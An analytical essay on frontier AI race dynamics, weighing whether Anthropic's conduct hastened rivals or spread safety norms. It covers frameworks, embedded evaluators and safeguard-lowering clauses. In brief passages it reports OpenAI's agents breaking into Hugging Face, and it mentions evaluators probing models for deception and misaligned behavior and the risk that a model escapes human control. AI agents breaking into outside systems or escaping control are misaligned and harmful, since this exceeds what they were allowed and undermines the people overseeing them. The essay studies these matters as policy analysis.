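Later models agree only in part. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and others in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. It also cites Fudenberg and Koh, who find that two firms keep racing when the risk of a shared disaster is low but not when it is high. If AI companies came to believe the danger was severe, a new competitor might not make them hurry.

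These models also differ on the effects of information. Armstrong and his co-authors find that the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capabilities, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. The findings concern different decisions. A company that knows a competitor is close has a reason to cut corners, but a company that can't see whether a competitor has slowed down has less reason to slow down itself.

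*To regulate or not* (2019) also concludes that larger races are more dangerous, but for a different reason. It models teams that always develop safely, teams that never do, and teams that do so under certain conditions. The more teams there are, the greater the chance that at least one never develops safely, and that team wins. A lab that keeps its promises would not be that team, but it could still add to the danger if its success attracted careless companies into the industry.

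### The launch of ChatGPT

The best evidence that a rival hurried because of Anthropic concerns the launch of ChatGPT. In June 2026, Reuters published an account of the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, which Inside Retail carried in full. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and later said it had held the model back to do safety research. Meanwhile, some OpenAI employees were building a "super-assistant", and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was working separately on a chat interface. At one point, OpenAI officials considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023.

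In mid-November 2022 Altman heard rumors of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One of Reuters' sources remembered being told to "ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, three to four months before the date it had considered.

Reuters attributes this to four anonymous people familiar with the matter. This is reasonably strong evidence about the timing but somewhat weaker evidence about Altman's motive, since people around a chief executive can be wrong about why he acted, and the account doesn't show that Anthropic was his only reason.

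It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI became less careful. Willison (2023) quotes a report in The Atlantic that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety functions, didn't realize ChatGPT had launched. This could mean that OpenAI skipped people it should have consulted, or that safety staff missed the launch because their colleagues thought it was minor. The company expected very little of ChatGPT. Employees who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days.

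Neither account identifies a safety test that OpenAI had planned and then dropped. GPT-4, the more capable model, still came out in March 2023. The evidence therefore supports the claim that fear of a competitor led to an earlier release, but whether the earlier release led to less care remains uncertain.

Anthropic had not released anything when OpenAI hurried, so a lab can set off a race with a product it is holding back if rivals hear about it. This makes it harder to judge how much credit Anthropic deserves for delaying its Mythos model in 2026. The delay gave Anthropic more time for precautions, but a rival that knew about the model could have felt the same pressure whether or not it was released.

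ChatGPT alarmed Google, which rushed out its own chatbot within months, so OpenAI, the earlier safety-motivated lab, also set off a race.

### Claude Code and the pressure on OpenAI

The two companies' positions changed in late 2025, when Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its tool for writing software. OpenAI, which earns much of its revenue from consumers, focused more on business customers and moved resources into Codex, its own coding product. Reuters also reports that Anthropic's rapid growth demoralized some OpenAI employees. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI evaluation company Arena, told Reuters that each new Anthropic release now leads people to expect one from OpenAI soon after, "and vice versa".

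This is good evidence that OpenAI reacted to Claude Code. To count the reaction toward the race effect, we would also need to know where OpenAI got the resources for Codex. If it took them from consumer products, it was as careful as before.

An episode from the same period shows that a company can hurry in this way. When Google's Gemini 3 became popular, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. According to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*, internal memos listed projects OpenAI was pausing, including advertising, shopping tools and health agents. None of these was safety research. The memos don't prove that safety work was unaffected, because a company in a hurry can also shorten its tests without announcing it.

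Competition for investors has also put pressure on caution about financial reporting. Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026 that it had filed confidentially to go public, and OpenAI followed a week later. Three people told Reuters that Altman had clashed with Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, over whether the company could meet the legal obligations of a listing so quickly. They said he told her to work it out or hire different bankers and lawyers. Friar later told advisers that the leadership agreed on the timing, and Altman said publicly that he didn't want to rush. The dispute suggests how OpenAI's leadership treats an internal objection when a competitor is ahead, though it concerned financial reporting and so isn't evidence about AI safety.

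### How fast Anthropic is moving

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published the results of an 11-week investigation into Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed most of it to help from AI.

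METR's figure is an estimate of pace, and a company could improve its models twice as fast and still test each one as thoroughly as before, particularly if AI also speeds up the testing. METR studied only Anthropic, so the figure contains no information about how OpenAI or Google tests models.

The 1.9 figure bears on rivals' care indirectly, through the pressure they feel. If Anthropic improves faster than its rivals, it will close the gap on any company ahead of it and leave the others further behind. If the rivals are speeding up just as much, their relative positions stay the same. Even if Anthropic is pulling ahead, nobody has measured how much testing a rival gives up for each month it falls behind, which we would need to know to turn the 1.9 into a race effect.

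Anthropic was concerned about how competitors would use the findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing what drives the speedup risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also cited commercial sensitivity, and acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

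The redactions keep Anthropic's methods from its rivals, but they can still learn from the published estimate how fast Anthropic is moving. In the Armstrong model, knowing a competitor's capability is enough to make a race more dangerous. Keeping the estimate secret would have had a drawback too, since the public and any government that wants companies to slow down need to know how fast those companies are moving.

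### Would the rivals have raced anyway?

The main objection to blaming a safety-motivated lab for a race is that its rivals were already racing. OpenAI and Google were competitors long before Anthropic existed. eKathimerini's *Ego, fear and money*, reprinted from The New York Times, traces the distrust of Google that motivated OpenAI's founding to a July 2015 party where Elon Musk and Google's Larry Page fell out over whether AI would destroy humanity. By November 2022 OpenAI already had two chatbot projects, and in late 2025 it was Google that prompted the code red.

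The objection is correct about much of the haste, and it makes the race effect smaller. Suppose a rival would test each model for eight weeks with no competitors, five weeks with every competitor except the lab, and four weeks with the lab competing too. The lab caused only one of the four lost weeks, because the other companies would have caused the other three without it. R0 is five weeks, so the race effect is one week, and without any norm effect the net bias is one week in the lab's favor.

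Subtracting the other competition, however strong it was, can only bring A closer to zero. A would be negative only if competition from the lab made rivals more careful, and their already racing is no reason to expect that. The objection is therefore a good argument against a large race effect, but it can't show that the comparison understates the lab's care.

The Armstrong model gives the same result. When no team knows anyone's capability and μ and e are both 1, each team's safety is 1/n. A lab that enters a race against two rivals therefore lowers each rival's safety from 0.50 to 0.33. With nine rivals, the drop is from 0.11 to 0.10. The reduction shrinks quickly as the number of teams grows, but it never reaches zero.

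Some of the lab's influence may also fade with time. If OpenAI would have launched its chatbot in March 2023 anyway, Anthropic only made the rush that followed start a few months earlier, and by 2026 this may make little difference. The influence would last longer if the rush created companies that would not otherwise exist. Critics of Anthropic have suggested this about xAI, now SpaceXAI, and Inflection, another AI startup. Others reply that both would have started anyway once ChatGPT came out. But if the Reuters account is right, Anthropic influenced when ChatGPT came out, so the launch was not wholly independent of Anthropic.

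The race effect is much larger if some of the lab's rivals exist only because of the lab. In the same version of the model, a lab that joins four existing rivals lowers their safety from 0.25 to 0.20, a race effect of 0.05. If one of those four exists only because of the lab, there would be three teams without the lab, with a safety of 0.33, and the race effect is 0.13.

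## How copied safety practices make the lab look ordinary

A lab can also make its rivals more careful, and the more careful they become, the smaller its visible lead in safety. This happens when Amodei's "Race to the Top" works as he hopes.

Anthropic publishes a safety method or policy, and other companies adopt it. Job candidates then add to the pressure to adopt it. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits came because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept, he asks them to "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Finally, lawmakers can require all companies to follow a practice that some already follow.

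Amodei has seen the recruiting step firsthand, though a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise the practice, so rivals may get an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care about it. This would weaken Amodei's evidence about why people join, but not the norm effect, because a rival that believes the exaggeration may still adopt the practice.

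To see how each step changes the comparison, suppose the lab scores 70 for care, does a quarter of all frontier work, and has rivals that would have scored 50 without it. Suppose also that there is no race effect and that each step raises the rivals' scores by a few points.

| Step | Rivals' care today (R1) | Observed gap | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence yet | 50 | 20 | +5 |
| Rivals adopt published methods | 54 | 16 | +8 |
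| Recruits explain their choice | 57 | 13 | +10.25 |
| Customers and the press ask for the same | 59 | 11 | +11.75 |
| A law requires the practice | 65 | 5 | +16.25 |

By the last row the lab has lost three quarters of its visible lead and more than tripled the good it does.

The steps differ in how long their effects last. A rival that adopted a practice to attract recruits can drop it when recruits stop asking about it, but a law continues to apply even if the lab that inspired it closes or changes its mind.

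Amodei says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works for a company that isn't in the lead, but less powerfully. Mowshowitz counters that a lab that could raise standards from second place has less need to push the frontier. The race effect depends heavily on how close the lab is to winning. If the norm effect depends less on this, a lab could give up some of its speed and keep most of its good influence. Nobody has measured how much either effect depends on the lab's position.

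### How frontier safety frameworks spread

The best-documented case is the frontier safety framework. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and each higher level required stricter security and safeguards. Anthropic also committed to pausing if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026.

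OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

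In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, Williams and Freund say that many companies modeled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's. They describe AI companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

The frameworks differ considerably. METR checked the twelve policies for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Nine set capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven express an intention to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate what they can do. xAI's policy, for instance, had conditions for halting a release but not development. Two of the elements most likely to slow a company down were therefore among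 those that spread least, even in the written policies.

### Influence or a shared cause

Frontier developers may have adopted similar safety policies because they faced similar pressures, rather than because they copied one another. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach (2026) notes that the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic frameworks share structural features, but thinks they may have developed in parallel under similar regulatory pressure. He concludes that the race-to-the-top claim is harder to falsify than it looks.

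METR says it introduced the idea in 2023, before Anthropic or any other company had such a policy. That autumn, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November. Without Anthropic, METR might have persuaded another company to go first, or failed to persuade any.

A shared cause makes the companies more alike without biasing the comparison, because it would have raised the rivals' care even without the lab. R0 is therefore the care the rivals would show today without the lab, not the care they showed before it acted. Suppose rivals scored 50 in 2023 and score 65 now. An observer might credit the lab with all 15 points, but if METR and governments would have produced 10 of them anyway, R0 is 60 and the norm effect is only 5. If the lab scores 70, the observed gap is 5, the clean gap is 10, and the net bias is −5. Using the rivals'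 2023 score as R0 would wrongly put the bias at −15.

The lab's influence on its rivals is hard to separate from outside pressure, because some of that pressure may come from the lab. Anthropic supported SB 53, and if Williams and Freund are right, its policy also helped to shape the law. Treating everything companies do because of SB 53 as the result of outside regulation would leave out part of Anthropic's influence. But the legislators deserve credit too, since they might have passed another safety law without any company's framework to build on.

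METR's role raises a similar difficulty, because the spread of frameworks may have needed both METR's idea and a company willing to try it. In that case, removing either one would have prevented the spread, and METR and the company could each truthfully claim the whole effect. Their claims are compatible because each is about what would have happened without that one contributor. Evidence of METR's importance therefore isn't automatically evidence against Anthropic's.

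#### What timing can show

The order of events can rule out some explanations. The Seoul commitments came five months after OpenAI's first framework, so they did not prompt it, unless OpenAI was preparing for something like them. Companies do act on what they expect. For example, OpenAI hurried to launch ChatGPT because of a chatbot that Anthropic had not released.

The fact that Anthropic adopted a safety policy first is much weaker evidence that it influenced others. A company whose founders cared most about safety would probably adopt one before its competitors even if they ignored it.

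If safety policies spread between companies through recruiting, the firms that compete with Anthropic for researchers should have the fullest ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind fit this prediction, since METR found all nine elements in both of their policies. But METR also found all nine in the policy of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi that probably loses few researchers to Anthropic, so recruiting can't be the whole explanation. G42 could have learned from the published policies or from METR, or it could have been responding to governments.

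Shared mistakes or quirks are better evidence of copying than shared good ideas, which companies can reach independently, and the frameworks have few of them in common. Anthropic had its safety levels, OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" thresholds, and Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels". The frameworks mainly share a general structure, which a company could have taken from METR as easily as from Anthropic. Drafts or testimony from the people who wrote OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies would be better evidence of whether they copied Anthropic than any comparison of dates.

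#### Learning from accidents

Companies also change after their own accidents, as OpenAI's recent history suggests. In March 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked the White House for a voluntary partnership between government and industry, and for protection from state laws it considered too burdensome. On September 9, 2026, it called for binding federal safety rules. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that it also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had lobbied against, and that the change brought it closer to Anthropic's position.

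Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. The incident gave OpenAI a strong reason to change course regardless of what Anthropic did. But it can't be the full explanation, because OpenAI had begun to change course before the break-in. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* describes how the company proposed in June that the most capable models undergo mandatory federal evaluations, along with a transparency system similar to SB 53's. The blueprint would not have let the government block a release.

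Anthropic may have influenced this shift indirectly through SB 53. Competition with Anthropic may also have made OpenAI less careful and so contributed to the break-in, in which case the race effect helped produce the later improvement. An observer would have trouble separating the race effect from the norm effect in such a change, even with full access to OpenAI's records.

### The announcements of November 30

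Timing alone proves little about whether one lab influenced another. For example, on November 30, 2026, Amodei announced Anthropic's pretraining delay, and hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay arguing for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

Anthropic announced changes to its own conduct. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company delayed the start of pretraining from November to January, although smaller experiments continued. It had already moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety, security and compliance work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model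 that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. These changes would raise L if Anthropic carries them out.

OpenAI's essay proposed that companies pass through a series of capability levels. Before moving up, a company would have to prove it had protected itself against the risks of the next level. The first thing to establish would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes it hard to compare their models.

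Nobody develops a system like this in a few hours, so OpenAI must have prepared most of its proposals before it saw Amodei's essay. Anthropic could have influenced the publication date, but it is unlikely to have influenced much of the content that day. The proposals also differ in that Amodei asked Congress for auditors and an authority that could ban dangerous models, while OpenAI didn't explain what the government's role would be or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

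The two companies also had shared reasons to speak. Democrats had just won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, and The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that these victories and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely. Both companies would have wanted to shape that legislation. November 30 was also the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch.

Anthropic's influence is more plausible over a longer period. Amodei had called for companies to "pace the frontier" in September, and Altman publicly agreed almost immediately. OpenAI's November essay may be part of a debate that Amodei started, even if it wasn't a reply to what he wrote that morning. But OpenAI had already delayed some of its own work before Anthropic announced its pretraining delay, so if one company's delays influenced the other's, the influence more likely ran from OpenAI to Anthropic.

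The essay alone doesn't raise R1, because it proposes rules that OpenAI would follow later. OpenAI promised to publish its perplexity results regularly, and it has released figures for its models over time. This is a real change in disclosure, but OpenAI itself proposed using perplexity to track capability, so there is little reason to credit Anthropic with the change.

### Embedded evaluators

Altman's promise about embedded evaluators is better evidence of influence. On September 12, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman responded that day by promising the same for OpenAI. A shared cause can't easily explain why Altman adopted Amodei's specific proposal on the same day, though it might explain why both companies wanted outside scrutiny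 that month.

Even so, Anthropic wasn't responsible for all of OpenAI's interest in independent assessment. OpenAI had asked for it in its September 9 statement, three days before Amodei's essay. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had also let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate on its premises for six days. Anthropic added the idea of giving assessors continuing access at the level of an employee.

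Both companies then became more cautious. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carries the report and the companies' replies. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

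On October 15 Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data or legally privileged information, and they generally can't see the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies.

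Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that METR may state publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for example, has a narrower task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

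OpenAI named four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and their terms were considerably narrower:

- Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". Apollo can explain the limits of its work publicly, but OpenAI selects the employees it speaks to.
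- METR examines misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed.
- Transluce reviews OpenAI's alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out, in a pilot that lasts six weeks. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
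- Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which to Mowshowitz looks a lot like contract work.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on so much of what the assessors examine. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that during his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni was one of three researchers OpenAI had recently fired, so he may have a grievance, but the published terms support his description.

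Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners for useful work, but he doesn't think it has kept Altman's promise. He also thinks Anthropic has stopped short of giving full employee-like access, because real access exposes trade secrets. The difference between the companies is therefore smaller than their strongest critics and supporters might suppose, though METR clearly has a stronger position at Anthropic than any assessor has at OpenAI.

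OpenAI had already accepted the principle of independent assessment before Amodei's essay. After the essay, it promised employee-level access but delivered limited pilots. The norm effect Anthropic can claim is therefore at most the difference between those pilots and what OpenAI would have done anyway, and other pressures account for some of that difference. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California had just sued OpenAI over its safety record, and that OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

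Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed that voluntary accord in late September. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but the accord doesn't specify how evaluators should work. Amodei presents the accord as support for steps like the ones he had proposed. If his essay helped put evaluation into the accord, some of the accord's pressure on OpenAI is also part of Anthropic's influence, but if the White House would have included it anyway, that pressure is a shared cause acting on both companies.

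### Adoption on paper

Someone listing companies' safety practices could now put "embedded evaluators" beside both Anthropic and OpenAI and see no difference between them, and could put "frontier safety framework" beside twelve companies. Practices spread more easily as written policies because job candidates, customers and journalists can read a policy but can't watch a company carry it out. A rival that wants to satisfy them can publish the policy first and may never do the more expensive work of carrying it out.

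Let D be the amount by which rivals' documents overstate their care. An observer who relies on those documents will estimate the gap as L − (R1 + D). Subtracting the clean gap, L − R0, leaves a bias of −S − D. Both terms make the comparison understate the lab's lead, but only the spillover, S, reflects a real improvement in rivals' care.

Suppose again that the lab scores 70 and its rivals would have scored 50 without it. The rivals copy the lab's policies, and their documents suggest a score of 65, but their conduct has improved only from 50 to 55.

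| | As the documents suggest | As the companies behave |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' care | 65 | 55 |
| Gap between lab and rivals | 5 | 15 |
| Norm effect | 15 | 5 |
| Total effect | +16.25 | +8.75 |

The lab is much more careful than its rivals, though a critic who reads the documents would say it is hardly more careful than anyone else. It has also made its rivals more careful, but by about half of the 15 points that a supporter might claim in reply.

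The lab's documents can overstate its care too. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case rested on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the results were little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size and the framing of the questions, among other problems. The errors would cancel in a comparison if documents overstated the lab's care and its rivals' care equally, but nobody knows whether they do.

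A commitment that exists only on paper can still lead a company to behave better later. Employees can object when their company breaks a published promise, and under SB 53 a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. But a company can write a less demanding document for the law. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet its legal obligations. Mowshowitz cites this as proof that a company will write one version for the law and another "for real".

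Evaluators inside the companies could discover how far each company's conduct falls short of its safety documents, but they don't have the same powers at every company. METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's practices, whereas Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company follows its safety commitments. If both companies fall short by the same amount, the public is more likely to learn about Anthropic's shortfall. Observers would then think Anthropic less careful than before without changing their view of OpenAI, so Anthropic could look worse because it allowed closer inspection.

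## How rivals change the lab's own conduct

The calculations so far hold the lab's care, L, fixed and let only its rivals react. But Anthropic also reacts to OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its safety policy has allowed it to lower its safeguards when a rival's are weaker, and OpenAI and DeepMind later adopted similar clauses.

### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

According to GovAI's account of how these clauses developed, Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, contained a narrow one. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help prevent the catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities.

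In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause considerably, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add only a little risk. It promised that if it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

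Google DeepMind's first framework had no such clause. In the second, published in February 2025, DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but it can still relax security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in a section on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. If every company accepted that last condition, no two could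 keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, but the companies could still lower their safeguards to just above the level of the least careful developer.

### Whether the clause spread as a norm

The dates are consistent with OpenAI and DeepMind having copied Anthropic's clause, since both added one to frameworks that had lacked it. OpenAI's clause also resembles Anthropic's fairly closely. Both apply when another developer reaches a dangerous capability without matching safeguards, and both require the company to be open about the risk.

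But a shared cause could explain much of this, since companies that worry about the same competitors could easily arrive at similar clauses on their own. When METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, it suggested that companies leave themselves a way out in case less careful developers pressed ahead. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also compared their models with other available models or tools in their first frameworks, all published in February 2025.

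If Anthropic's example did persuade its rivals, it lowered their care by a means other than competition. The simplest way to count this is to subtract it from the norm effect. Suppose a lab's good practices raise its rivals' care by 10 points and its escape clause lowers it by 4, so the norm effect is 6. Since the net bias is A − N, an escape clause that rivals copy makes the lab look better by comparison, just as a race does.

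These clauses make a company less careful only if it invokes them, or prepares less because it expects to. GovAI explains what the clauses permit but gives no example of a company invoking one. There is therefore much better evidence that companies have adopted the clauses than that the clauses have made them less careful.

### GovAI's objections

The argument for these clauses is that if a terrorist can already get help from another company's model, strict safeguards on one company's model may have large downsides and prevent very little harm. GovAI grants that this argument is appealing but doubts that companies can tell when it applies.

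A company would have to establish that a competitor's model is as dangerous as its own and less well protected. Anthropic found it hard to judge the danger of even its own model. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it used stronger protections without having determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. It would know even less about a competitor's model, and it might not be able to see some of the competitor's safeguards.

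The company would also have to know that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. GovAI gives several reasons why lowering them might. A terrorist may not know about a competitor's badly protected model, or may get more help by combining two models with different strengths. Models that give bad health advice harm more people when more people use them. If one badly controlled model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, adding a second could double the chance of an escape. GovAI finds it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety because a competitor had caused more deaths.

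Even accurate comparisons could gradually erode standards. One careless company could prompt all the others to lower their safeguards, or many companies could each make a small reduction that seemed harmless on its own.

These clauses also allow contamination, because the lab compares itself with its rivals as they are today (R1), not as they would have been without it (R0). If a rival dropped its safeguards to keep up with the lab, the lab could cite harm it had helped to cause as a reason to lower its own safeguards. None of the clauses GovAI quotes requires a company to check whether it contributed to a rival's weaker safeguards.

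### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the pause commitment. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic previously started from a high level of future safeguards and could lower it if competitors did less. It now starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. For example, security strong enough to stop governments from stealing its models has become a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards.

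If Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing, the old and new policies could lead to the same safeguards. But GovAI's brief suggests that it often doesn't know. When in doubt, Anthropic had to keep the stronger safeguards under the old policy, but it can keep the weaker ones under the new policy.

The commitments about competitors appear in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), here in version 3.1, which took effect in April:

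- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay its own work if necessary.
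- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Under the policy, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the pace of progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as in an earlier period. That is close to a doubling, but the policy's baseline is progress without significant help from AI.

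The commitments in the appendix don't require Anthropic to delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. This may well be the usual case, since Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's duty to match a rival's safeguards also depends on strong evidence of them, so a rival can release Anthropic from that duty by keeping its safeguards secret. A rival that exaggerated its safeguards could impose the duty instead. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could design a risk report that Meta or xAI couldn't easily game.

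Anthropic promised more disclosure alongside these changes. If the risk from the industry is high and Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because competitors' models are also dangerous, it must explain how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic's mission, must approve the report.

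### The collective-action argument

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective-action problem. If one developer pauses to improve safety while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund largely accept this argument, but they report another reason for the change. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. That incentive came partly from the policy's design, so rivals don't account for the whole change.

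Whether the lab would help by stopping frontier work depends on how its rivals would respond. Suppose the lab scores 70 for care and does a quarter of frontier work, and competition from it has lowered its rivals' scores from 50 to 35. The industry's average is 43.75. If the lab stops and its rivals take over its work without becoming more careful, the average falls to 35. If they return to their earlier level of care, it rises to 50. Stopping therefore helps if the rivals recover more than 8.75 of the 15 points they lost, leaving aside any safety research the lab could no longer do. Anthropic's argument for continuing is strongest if its rivals are mainly racing one another, and it weakens the more they are responding to competition from Anthropic.

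Williams and Freund at first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively. They thought that a public pause would have been a credible warning and would have attracted more attention than a report that admits a high risk while the company releases the model anyway. They also feared that companies that had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's would weaken their commitments without copying its new reports. They became more positive after studying the policy more closely, partly because they thought it was better for the company to admit real constraints than to retain a promise it wouldn't keep. They also liked the promise to match better safeguards and urged other companies to copy it.

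Critics said Anthropic did too little to promote regulation, given its own view that no company can solve the problem alone. This criticism became somewhat weaker in November, when Amodei proposed federal legislation. UA.News quotes him as saying that putting the requirements into law is "the only way to ensure widespread compliance".

Anthropic can also become more careful without waiting for its rivals. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time. No rival had to promise the same. Tech Trenches contrasts this with a June pledge to slow down only if every rival did too. Competition still makes such a decision harder. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that safety measures "could slow our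 capability gains relative to competitors".

### How matching changes the gap

In the earlier example, the lab's competition lowered its rivals' scores from 50 to 35. The lab's own score stays at 70 if it ignores this change, but falls 6 points to 64 if it drops by 40 percent as much as they did.

| How much of the rivals' fall the lab follows | Lab's care | Rivals' care | Observed gap | Clean gap | Total effect |
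|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 35 | 35 | 20 | −6.25 |
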